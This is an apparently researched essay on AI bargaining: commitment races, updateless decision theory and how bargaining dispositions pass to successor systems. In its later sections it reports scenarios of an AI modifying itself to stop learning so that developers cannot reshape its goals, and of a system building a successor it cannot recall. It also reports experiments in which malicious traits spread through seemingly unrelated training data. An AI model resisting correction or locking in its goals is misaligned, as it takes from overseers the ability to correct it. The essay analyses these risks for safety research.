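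People also behave better than the theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game, where a refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves, simultaneously, to a minimum share. Both sides committed to roughly half, although theory predicted that the responder would hold out for 10 euros and get it. In the later rounds, they wasted almost no money, while players in the same game without commitments still made costly refusals. This is evidence that the power to commit need not lead to disaster. But the players had an obvious even split to aim for, several rounds to learn in, and only a few euros at risk each time. Two AI systems in their first serious crisis would have no practice rounds, and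 they might not agree on what counts as an even split.

### Three remedies that can fail

DiGiovanni examines three ways to reduce the danger of blind commitment by making agents less blind, and claims that none of them guarantees peace. He does not claim that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sets out his assumptions, which are generous. There are two agents with no private information, and they can make fully credible commitments, including conditional ones.

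The simplest approach is to look before committing. Suppose agent A has registered its policy on a server that agent B can read. B could look up A's demand and then choose a compatible one. But A can anticipate this and write its policy to demand more from any agent that looked. An agent that looks probably means to adapt to what it finds, so A has reason to think a higher demand will succeed.

Suppose A will demand 60 if B looks, and B wants no more than an even split. If B looks, it gets 40. If B commits to 50 without looking, it gets 50 when A is content with half and 10 when A has committed to 60 regardless. Not looking is the better choice if B thinks there is less than a one in four chance that A has made that commitment. Even an agent with fair intentions may therefore prefer to stay ignorant.

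B could instead commit without looking but include a promise to lower its demand if the two demands clash. As in the first version of the 100-unit game, this avoids a fight but rewards a rival for asking for more. DiGiovanni adds that A doesn't have to guess whether B has made such a promise, because A's policy can check whether B's policy backs down and, if it does, demand more. A more careful design, called a renegotiation program, avoids this particular weakness.

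Both remedies fail because one side adapts to the other, which then exploits this. The third remedy avoids this by relying on similarity. Near-copies can each hold back because they expect the other to do the same. Some writers on LessWrong expect this to hold well beyond near-copies. They think any agents capable enough to bargain over high stakes will have converged on the same decision procedure, because most kinds of problem have a best method and capable agents find it.

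In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that agents will converge on one method of bargaining. They may have to commit before they are capable enough to have converged. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a dispute differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. It is also unclear what a best method would be. Unlike the best way to factor a number, the best way to bargain depends on who else is doing it, and agents with different histories may have adapted to different opponents. Finally, an agent that expects its rival to concede has an incentive to make its own reasoning less like the rival's, so that it can demand more without expecting the rival to do the same.

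One reader objected that agents do not need such a close resemblance. A might read B's code and see that B refuses high demands, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter, but replied that an agent committed to a high demand can make the same argument in reverse, since its rivals can read its code and see that it will not settle for less. This reply counters the claim that capable agents will always avoid catastrophe, but gives much less support to the claim that they will often fail, which DiGiovanni does not expect.

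### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks this argument depends on agents behaving like idiots when they meet a rival who seems committed. In reply to Kokotajlo, he proposed accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that a player who makes one expects to get less than from a fair split. In his example, two players divide $10, and one regards $5 each as fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. The player demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and making the demand earlier or more firmly does not raise that amount.

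In the 100-unit game, a fight still leaves the aggressor with 10, so the rule must be a little stricter. If B accepts A's demand for 60 with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 50*p*. When both agents regard 50 as fair, B has to keep that payoff below 50, so it accepts with a probability just under 0.8.

Against a rival that demands 60 no matter what, B averages about 34 under this policy, when giving in would have brought 40. B accepts that risk because a rival that understands the policy has no reason to demand 60. B is no longer a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, since it sometimes fights when yielding would be better from that moment on.

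Now suppose that A and B each believe 60 is their own fair share. B thinks A deserves only 40, so it must keep A's expected payoff from demanding 60, which is 10 + 50*p*, below 40. The probability of acceptance therefore falls to just under 0.6. If A still demands 60, the two fight slightly more than 40% of the time.

That is a lot of fighting, but rigid commitments would lead to a fight every time. The advantage of Yudkowsky's rule grows as the disagreement shrinks. If each side thought 52 was its fair share, each would accept the other's demand about nine times in ten, while two rigid demands for 52 would still make war certain. In Kokotajlo's story, two systems with slightly different definitions of bullying end up in all-out conflict, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule they would face only a small risk of it.

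The rule depends on the other side responding to incentives, so DiGiovanni's objection to simply insisting on fair terms applies here too. B's policy cannot deter a rival that committed to 60 without considering that policy.

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each side first proposes the division it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for both sides but worse by more for itself, until the two sets of offers meet. Some value is lost, but the result is better than war, and neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. DiGiovanni asks whether both sides would agree to use the procedure. He imagines a well-meaning system, Friendly, and a rival, Clippy, that expects Friendly to back down without it. If Clippy agrees, Friendly can demand more, because incompatible demands no longer lead to war, so Clippy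 refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reply. He thinks agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases safely, but he is less confident about the systems people will build. In textbook game theory, a player should make the best response to what others do. A developer might build that rule into a system, or the system might learn it while still immature. By the time the system could improve its own design, it might already have started thinking about commitment races and see a reason to commit at once.

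Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was not sure a good solution exists even in theory. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, and two such agents can still make incompatible demands. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky had described his own conduct in one game without showing how to generalise it. Yudkowsky conceded that there is a structural problem he does not know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

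Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, though he still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. Bullying benefits an agent only if enough of the agents it meets give in. In the 100-unit game, if more than one rival in five would fight for an even split and the rest would yield, an agent does better by offering everyone half than by demanding 60. Evolution and culture have given people many defences against exploitation, so Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may acquire similar ones. He thinks they will most likely argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually establish a stable order.

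### Thinking longer without looking

An agent also has less reason to rush into a commitment if it can think for a long time without learning about its rivals. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could make a modest early change to itself, resolving to keep studying bargaining in general but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do. It would then avoid both committing hastily and learning things that might make it give in.

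*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), builds a full solution on a similar idea. The post argues that there is hardly any time pressure, because the main deadline is the moment when an agent looks at the other's commitment. Until then, the agent can reason at leisure and choose a demand close to an even split. It should also attach a limited punishment in case the demands overlap. In the post's example, two agents each commit to 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The process stops when both have 47 per cent, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6 per cent of the pie and does not start a war.

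Within days the author had withdrawn part of the argument. On 13 April the author put the chance that it worked at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately and so learn what it was trying not to know. On 16 April the author described a "potentially fatal flaw". A careful agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had committed before it could have known about the exception. This would spare the agent some conflicts without encouraging rash commitments, since the exception applies only to rivals that did not know about it. But if careful agents reason this way, a rival that rashly commits to a large demand wins, so agents again gain by committing in ignorance.

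The author still thinks the punishment rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. Its protection weakens quickly as the overlap grows. With the same rate of punishment, two agents that each demanded 60 of the 100 units would each get 20, more than the 10 they would get from fighting but less than half the 50 they would get from an even split.

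## Updateless agents and policies fixed from an immature prior

An agent could adopt a single rule of always acting as it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to acting, instead of making commitments one at a time. The rule would cover even situations the agent has never thought about. This is the idea behind *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first described on LessWrong.

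### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on the evidence, then picks the act that looks best. An updateless agent uses its prior to pick the whole policy that looks best, then does what that policy prescribes for the evidence it sees.

Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays.

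McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formal version. For every possible policy *f*, the agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *E* is a way the world might go, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values *E*. The agent does this before it receives any input. It chooses the policy with the highest total and from then on only looks up what that policy prescribes. If it remembers the policy, it never has to calculate an expected value again, so any mistake in the original probabilities stays in the policy.

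Dai's first version of updateless decision theory evaluated each act separately, which could leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes an agent that sees one side of a coin and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side would have chosen differently. If the agent evaluates each act separately, it might take $10 because it expects the simulation to do the same. The agent takes $20 if it instead chooses a single policy for both sides of the coin.

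The wiki also explains how updatelessness affects threats. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge would only leave her worse off, so an agent that looks only at future consequences would not take it. If Bob foresees this, he steals. An updateless Alice would take revenge, and if Bob can tell, he probably won't steal from her. Similar reasoning supports refusing to pay a blackmailer. But updatelessness also makes an agent's own threats more believable, so a world of updateless agents would not necessarily be more peaceful.

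### A standard of rationality or a useful tactic

UDT is a theory of what it means to decide well. An agent could reject the theory and still behave updatelessly because agents that do so get better outcomes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's critique of a closely related theory, illustrates this distinction with a choice between taking one or both of two transparent boxes. Taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, but almost everyone who takes one gets a million dollars, while most who take both get $1,000. The critic holds that taking both is still rational, even though people disposed to take one end up richer.

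*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) examines what could persuade someone to become updateless, given that the updateless act is, to a first approximation, "bad by one's current lights". The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats updateless behaviour as cooperation with one's past self, which one can value without changing one's theory of rational choice.

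How a bad policy would persist depends on why the agent is updateless. An agent that accepts UDT as its standard keeps to the policy because it doesn't consider this a mistake. An agent that uses updatelessness as a tactic has to bind itself, or it would abandon the policy as soon as following it went against its interests. It may later want help escaping the commitment if an outside mechanism enforces it, but may no longer want it if it has rewritten its own reasoning.

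The tactic also gives an agent reason to change itself early. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that reasons about the causal effects of its acts will commit to paying before the predictor scans it, because the scan will then detect the commitment. After the scan, it will refuse to commit, even if the coin has not landed yet. Changing itself helps such an agent only by influencing predictions that others have not yet made.

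Kokotajlo connected this to commitment races, writing in *The Commitment Races problem* that "going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". He had resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

### An immature prior in the 100-unit game

Suppose A becomes updateless while believing that 90 per cent of its counterparts will yield to a demand for 60 and that the other 10 per cent have committed to demanding 60 themselves. It can demand 60 from everyone, or it can accommodate by splitting evenly with those who have not committed and accepting 40 from those who have. Demanding looks better, so A adopts that policy. Much better evidence later puts the share of committed counterparts at 50 per cent.

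| Share of counterparts committed to 60 | A demands 60 | A accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (A's prior) | 55 | 49 |
| 50% (better evidence) | 35 | 45 |

A keeps demanding 60. It now loses an average of 10 units per encounter and fights in half of them, but this is still the best policy according to its prior.

A could have chosen a policy with an exception, such as "demand 60 unless committed rivals turn out to be common". UDT allows this, since an updateless policy can respond to evidence. But such an exception has the same weakness as a promise to back down. If A expects every rival to exploit the exception by committing to 60, it would get 40 each time, compared with 55 from standing firm, so A leaves the exception out.

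If 30 per cent of rivals had turned out to be committed anyway, A would have been right to stand firm, earning 45 rather than the 40 it would get with the exception. Above 40 per cent, however, A would have done better with the exception even if every rival exploited it. Refusing to adapt can therefore be sensible, but how sensible depends on A's guess at this percentage, made before it knew much.

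### How long to think before fixing a policy

Dai's original proposal assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging the consequences of its choices, and left open how to handle mathematical uncertainty. Real agents do not know everything that follows from what they know. A rival's decision procedure is a computation, so working out what it will do is a kind of mathematics, as is studying game theory. As Kokotajlo pointed out, an agent must therefore decide how much of this thinking to do before it commits. It may end up with a policy like A's if it does too little, or discover a rival's commitment and give in to it if it does too much.

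Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates the difficulty by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi, so that the payment depends on whether the digit is odd or even. An agent that expects such a bet has reason not to let its choice depend on the digit. But knowing the digit may be useful to it in many other ways, and the same conflict arises for every fact it could work out.

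One reader suggested that an agent should update on everything it calculates and be updateless only about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, though it would lose some bets like the one on pi. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp. He worried more that other agents might not give up the advantages of ignoring what they calculate, especially if they had made commitments before their beliefs had time to converge.

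### Soto's argument and the replies to it

Soto argues that updateless agents still face the trade-off behind commitment races, in which adapting to a rival avoids a fight but invites exploitation. He was responding to a motto he had heard in discussions of conflict between AI systems, that various problems won't arise because superintelligences will be updateless. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't remove the trade-off. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, a rival can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a fixed policy. Which facts to use depends on the prior, so agents with different priors may settle on policies that clash.

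Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to avoid learning. Soto agreed, and conceded that he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. His argument is about which information an agent lets affect its choices. For example, A could read every available report about its rivals and still demand 60.

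Soto also addresses the expectation, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that superintelligences will be clever enough to coordinate without waste. He argues that more capable agents will find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take a little extra, just as a Go system that improves finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will converge on one degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily from the start. But he also thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe in practice, because of the heuristics and values that agents are likely to have. If so, most agents could think for a long time before fixing a policy, and the immature-prior problem would be much less common than the abstract argument suggests.

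Another reader observed that updateless commitments help only when others can predict the agent better than chance. An agent can make prediction hard, for example by basing part of its decision on quantum randomness. In the 100-unit game, A would lose nothing by keeping its exception if rivals could not detect it. The objection is weaker when systems can read each other's code, although randomness can still hide the outcome of a choice.

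It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings and go broke, because they stake so much on their prior being right. Flexible agents avoid the worst fights but may lose most of their resources to exploitation. Dai himself wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was not sure updateless decision theory was even on the right track.

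### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent could keep some ability to correct itself. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. An AI system that commits early might never have considered that some rivals hold a particular standard of fairness. If it later discovers this, a *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had at the outset, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

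One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy against a normal predictor is to dare whatever happens, because the predictor foresees this and swerves. She has never considered a "crazy" predictor that always dares, and the possibility occurs to her only after the predictor has dared.

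An ordinary agent would now swerve, since −1 is better than −10 whichever kind of predictor it faces. An open-minded updateless agent treats the dare only as the source of a new idea, and asks what probability *p* it should have given to crazy predictors before the game began. Always daring is worth −10*p*, while swerving in response to a dare is worth −1, so Alice swerves only if *p* is above one in ten. If she settles on one in twenty, she drives on and crashes, because by her revised prior the risk was worth taking to make normal predictors swerve.

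Whether she swerves then depends on how she chooses *p*, which Macé and colleagues leave open. If she splits the probability evenly between the two kinds of predictor, *p* is one half and she swerves. A popular rule in the philosophical literature keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses fixed but does not directly limit the probability of the new one.

An open-minded agent can also be exploited. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising would expose her to this trick, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to such exploitation, and they prefer the optimal one.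 If one predictor in five is crazy, Alice gets −2 on average by refusing to revise, compared with −1 every time by revising.

Open-mindedness would not necessarily help A in the 100-unit game. A knew that some rivals commit but was wrong about how many. Learning that half of them do is ordinary evidence, which does not by itself justify a new prior. If A had instead never realised that its rivals have the same incentive to commit as it does, then once it thought of this, it could conclude that its prior should have been closer to 50 per cent and stop demanding 60. Whether open-mindedness helps therefore depends largely on whether a discovery counts as a new idea or as new evidence about an old one, and a rival could try to present one as the other.

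An agent might also stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could want to fix its policy permanently to save computation, or because it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment and renew the incentive to commit early. Soto thinks open-mindedness does not remove the trade-off and only helps identify which partial commitments look good given current knowledge. Demski (2024) disputes this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

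In 2025 DiGiovanni gave a simple example of how closed-mindedness can harm an agent. Alice, worried about conflict with Bob, commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. She has not thought of Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers, which would have given her more bargaining power. Her hasty commitment avoids conflict but lets Bob exploit her by keeping almost 80 per cent.

DiGiovanni also proposed a broader version, which Clifton suggested. An agent should be free to revise its plans in light of any refinement that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse, including changes to what it counts as good reasoning. But the agent still has to define wisdom. Suppose an AI system commits to doing what a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted, and defines that version as having its latest hypotheses, principles for setting priors and view of what kinds of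 things exist. Later it rejects Bayesian reasoning altogether and no longer thinks in terms of priors. Under its definition it must still consult a prior, so it has locked itself into a theory of knowledge that it no longer accepts. DiGiovanni leaves open what definition would be good enough to fix in advance, and warns that competition may push an agent into some decisions before it has found one.

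### Systems without an explicit prior

Developers do not build today's language models this way. A model does not derive its policy from an explicit table of probabilities, and it has no obvious moment at which it becomes updateless. But reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn more reward, somewhat resembles choosing a policy from a prior. The mix of training situations acts as the prior, and the model carries the resulting behaviour into situations that the mix may represent poorly.

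The resemblance is limited, however. The model can still respond to new evidence in a conversation, and its developer can retrain it. Standard training methods also credit a response only with the reward from its own episode. If a developer used them to train a model on counterfactual mugging, the model would learn from the heads episodes to keep its $100, because the $10,000 would arrive in other episodes. Such training could produce rigid habits, but it would not reliably produce updateless choices.

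A capable model might instead decide through its own reasoning to become updateless, perhaps after reading the posts discussed here. Like Kokotajlo's resolution, this decision would have little effect until the model could bind itself, for example by controlling how a successor is built. Soto thinks a superintelligence's decision theory may depend on accidents of its training, and that nobody yet knows which heuristics training will instil or how they will generalise. He suggests that if developers saw an early system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things that seem safe for it to know, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.

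## How bargaining dispositions pass to modified and successor systems

The first powerful AI systems may not stay in charge for long. They could modify themselves or hand over to a *successor system*, a new system that they or their developers build to take over their role. A flaw in bargaining behaviour is locked in only if it survives such changes. Whether it survives depends on what passes from the old system to the new one, and on whether anyone is able and willing to stop the flaw from passing on.

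### Why agents keep goals more reliably than methods

An agent that can rewrite itself will judge each possible change by the goals it has now. An agent that wants to cure disease, for example, will not make itself want to restore forests instead, because it would then cure less disease. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Steve Omohundro in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed preserving one's desires among the means that serve a wide range of ends. Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim in *Instrumental Divergence* and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires has some bias towards preserving them. He also found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, which would count against irrevocable commitments.

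The argument assumes that the agent predicts future outcomes and judges them by its present goals, that it can foresee how a change would alter its behaviour, and that its goals do not favour the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that "model-free" agents, which learn which actions bring reward without modelling what those actions lead to, do not meet the first condition.

Most of a bargaining policy is a means to the agent's goals, so goal preservation does not protect it. If A only wants as many units as it can get, and learns that far more rivals have committed to demanding 60 than it thought, that goal gives it a reason to stop demanding 60. The exceptions are policies that work only if the agent cannot drop them, such as binding commitments, and updateless policies, which the agent judges from an earlier standpoint.

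A disposition that the agent values for its own sake is better protected. The spiteful agent from the 100-unit game, for example, subtracts 0.6 times its rival's share from its own. It values a fight at 4, but it values a deal that gives it 30 and its rival 70 at −12. A successor without spite would accept that deal, since 30 is more than the 10 it would get from fighting. The spiteful agent would therefore expect such a successor to make deals that the spiteful agent considers worse than fighting, so it has reason not to build one.

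An agent may also want to stop learning before its developers have finished shaping its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that if learning changes an agent's goals, the agent may prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. In the computing example, suppose A currently values the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and expects more human feedback to make it value the Nash division, which gives it less. By A's current standard, the feedback would make it worse at achieving fairness. A developer can avoid this by giving A, from the outset, the goal of following whatever its overseers consider fair. The feedback then informs A about its goal without changing it.

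The same paper warns that agents may remove their own tendency to explore, because trying an unfamiliar option usually looks worse than taking the best one they know. An agent convinced that rivals exploit every concession would have to make some concessions to find out whether it was wrong. If its designers had programmed it to make such concessions occasionally, it might remove that behavior, and a mistaken belief could then last as long as its goals do.

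In all these cases developers could step in if they controlled the changes. The agent's own motives would not bring about the correction.

### What a causal decision theorist would build

A causal decision theorist chooses the act it expects to cause the best results. An evidential decision theorist also considers what its choice reveals about things it cannot affect, such as what a near-copy is about to do. A causal decision theorist that can modify itself may not remain one, as a simple Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

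Each player can cooperate by giving up one point so that the other player gains two. Each ends up with one point if both cooperate and zero if neither does.

On Monday, A builds a successor that will play this game against two rivals, X and Y. On Tuesday, X will read the successor's code and cooperate only if the successor will cooperate with X. Y already fixed its move on Sunday. It studied A's code, predicted what kind of successor A would build, and chose to cooperate only if it expected that successor to cooperate with Y.

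On Monday, A builds a successor that will deal with X and Y. What A builds affects what X does. A successor that cooperates with X earns 1 and one that defects earns 0, so A makes it cooperate with X. Y, however, chose its move on Sunday by predicting what A would build, and A can no longer change that move. If Y chose to cooperate, the successor earns 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Y chose to defect, the successor earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns more in either case, so A makes the successor defect against Y. Y predicted this and chose to defect too, so both earn 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated.

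Writers on LessWrong call such a successor "son-of-CDT", after causal decision theory (CDT). It cooperates only where the other side's cooperation depends on something that happens after the change. A successor that cooperates more generally would do well in future games, but A expects one with an exception for Y to do better still. The exception would also survive later redesigns, because the successor would still regard Y's old prediction as beyond its influence and see no gain in removing the exception.

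Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a theory is a weak candidate for the right account of rational choice if it advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible, though it deserves credit for letting them identify its flaws. In the two-rival example, such an agent corrects only part of what Yudkowsky and Soares regard as the flaw. How much this harms bargaining depends on how often rivals commit to policies based on information about an earlier version of the system. If most rivals can inspect the new system, son-of-CDT may cooperate fairly well.

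DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the broader claim that attitudes about decision theory "aren't self-correcting". He concludes that future AI systems' incentives to use safe Pareto improvements could depend on the attitudes of earlier systems or people, even if nobody had locked those attitudes in. The broader claim is plausible because experience can't show which decision theory is right the way it can show which chess openings win. After A's successor and Y both defect, causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on how many points each side scored but disagree about whether anyone made a mistake. The causal theorist says the successor made the best of a bad situation, while the evidential theorist says its disposition created the situation.

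Greater intelligence might not end the disagreement either. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* suggests that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but that their self-improvement may have limits. The post compares this to repeatedly adding 1, which produces ever larger numbers but never reaches infinity.

### Training can still change a decision theory

An attitude that does not correct itself may still be easy for someone else to change. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning changed such an attitude in Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The model played 32 versions of the small dilemma above, each against another instance of itself that had read the same prompt. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each had to decide whether to hold or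 slash their price.

For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and calculated each one's average score against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. This favours defection even when the group would be better off cooperating. If nine answers in ten cooperate, a cooperating answer averages about 0.8 points and a defecting one about 1.8. Defection spreads during training until every answer defects and scores 0.

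Kimi's answers to abstract questions about decision theory also changed. Over 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers switched from matching only evidential decision theory to matching only causal decision theory, and two switched the other way.

The post presents this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. Developers are unlikely to train commercial models on such pure examples, the pressure may be much weaker in ordinary multi-agent training, and later training might easily reverse the effect. A commenter also doubted that a model really prefers any one decision theory, and suspected that it names whichever theory the questioner seems to favour. But the trained model defected more, so its behaviour changed as well as its stated opinion.

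Lock-in could begin with a developer unintentionally giving a model a new decision theory while training it for something else. But 70 training steps were enough to shift the attitude, so a developer who noticed the problem could probably shift it again, at least in a model like Kimi. Self-correction matters most once developers no longer do the training.

### Successors built for a treaty or a demand

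A system that can choose its successor's goals can turn a promise into something the successor wants. Clifton's proposal that rivals jointly build a successor to carry out a treaty relies on this. The successor would have no more reason to abandon the treaty than A has to abandon medicine. The same technique can also make a demand permanent, because a successor that wants 60 units for their own sake will not reconsider whether 60 is still a sensible demand.

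Such a successor may inherit the demand without the reasoning behind it. A may have chosen 60 because it believed that few rivals had committed. If A told the successor to ask for less should that belief prove false, the instruction would have the same weakness as any promise to back down. A therefore has a motive to pass on the number without the reason. To make the demand believable, it may also have to give up its power to recall the successor. A or its developer could prevent a mistaken demand before the handover, but perhaps neither could afterwards.

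Building a successor jointly does not remove the bargaining problem, because the two sides must first agree on what it will value. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, system A insists that its values get a 50 per cent share in the successor, while system B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so the older systems' bargaining policies cause a catastrophe before a successor exists to prevent it.

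A more promising design gives the successor a *surrogate goal*, an added goal meant to attract threats that rivals would otherwise aim at what the original agent cares about. For example, A might build a successor that minds the deletion of a certain worthless file slightly more than an attack on A's hospitals. A rival would then gain more by threatening the file. If the successor gives in exactly as often as before, the rival loses no bargaining power, and carrying out the threat destroys only the file.

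If A gives the successor its new goal first and lets it choose its own demands, the successor has a reason to be careful, because it minds losing the file. If A chooses the demands beforehand, A can make them recklessly high, because it expects threats to target the file, which it doesn't care about. A rival that foresees these inflated demands may reject the arrangement. DiGiovanni therefore wants to work out which bargaining decisions people and early AI systems should leave to successors that already have surrogate goals.

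### Traits that pass through ordinary development

Developers can also carry a bargaining disposition forward without intending to. In *distillation*, they train a new model to reproduce the outputs of an older one. If those outputs come from negotiations, the new model will probably pick up the older model's usual demands, but it may not pick up behaviour that the negotiations never triggered. For example, if no one betrayed the older model in them, the new model may not learn to punish betrayal permanently, even if the older model would have done so.

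Some traits pass from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. In another test, the model that wrote the numbers had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, while models in the control groups almost never did.

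The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the initial networks that developers adapt. When they share a base model, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move its internal settings towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A developer who removed every aggressive negotiation from the training data might therefore still pass on the teacher's aggression, but could probably prevent this kind of transfer by using a different base model for the student. Cloud and colleagues did not test spite or standards of fairness, which may not spread in the same way.

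A model that grades another model's answers during training can influence it even if the two have different base models. If the grader treats any concession as weakness, it will give higher scores to answers without concessions, and training will reinforce those answers. The new model could then bargain harder than the grader does, because it learns from the grader's scores rather than from the grader's own behavior.

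Old decisions also persist in specifications because developers reuse text that seemed to work. DiGiovanni imagines a rule that forbids a system to change its values without human approval. The rule sensibly protects against misalignment, but it would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult people. Developers could easily add this exception to any new version, but only if someone had thought of the problem.

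### A new choice with each generation

At every handover they control, developers have a chance to change which bargaining dispositions are passed on. They can pick another base model, replace the grader or test the new system against unfamiliar opponents. Affonso measured large swings in cooperation between model versions, which suggests that dispositions often fail to carry over even when nobody is trying to remove them.

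One commenter on the Kimi experiment argued that commercial pressure may push developers towards better choices, since a company loses money if copies of its own system sabotage one another. Another replied that preventing this requires only son-of-CDT, so a company has no commercial reason to make its systems reason well about decision theory more generally. The first answered that training against defection would probably have wider effects, because the main alternatives to CDT that a model already knows, such as functional and evidential decision theory, also support cooperation between copies. Leading models' current stated views are consistent with this. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. However, cooperating with a copy is much easier than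 agreeing with another company's system about what is fair.

How long a flaw lasts also depends heavily on how reliably each generation copies it. If a flaw has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each handover, and nothing reintroduces it, its chance of surviving ten is about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent per handover, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Accidental copying through data and graders is probably closer to the 90 per cent rate, especially when developers change base models. A system that designs its own successors and values the flawed disposition as an end in itself could come close to the 99 per cent rate, because it would check each successor for the disposition and correct any that lacked it.

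## Experiments on whether trained dispositions resist later correction

Developers can keep a bad bargaining disposition out of the next generation only if retraining removes it. Researchers have tested whether retraining removes other traits by training a value, a motive or a harmful habit into a language model, then training the model in another direction and measuring what remains. Some traits have lasted through several later stages of training, while others have almost disappeared within 200 training examples.

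### What it means for a trait to resist

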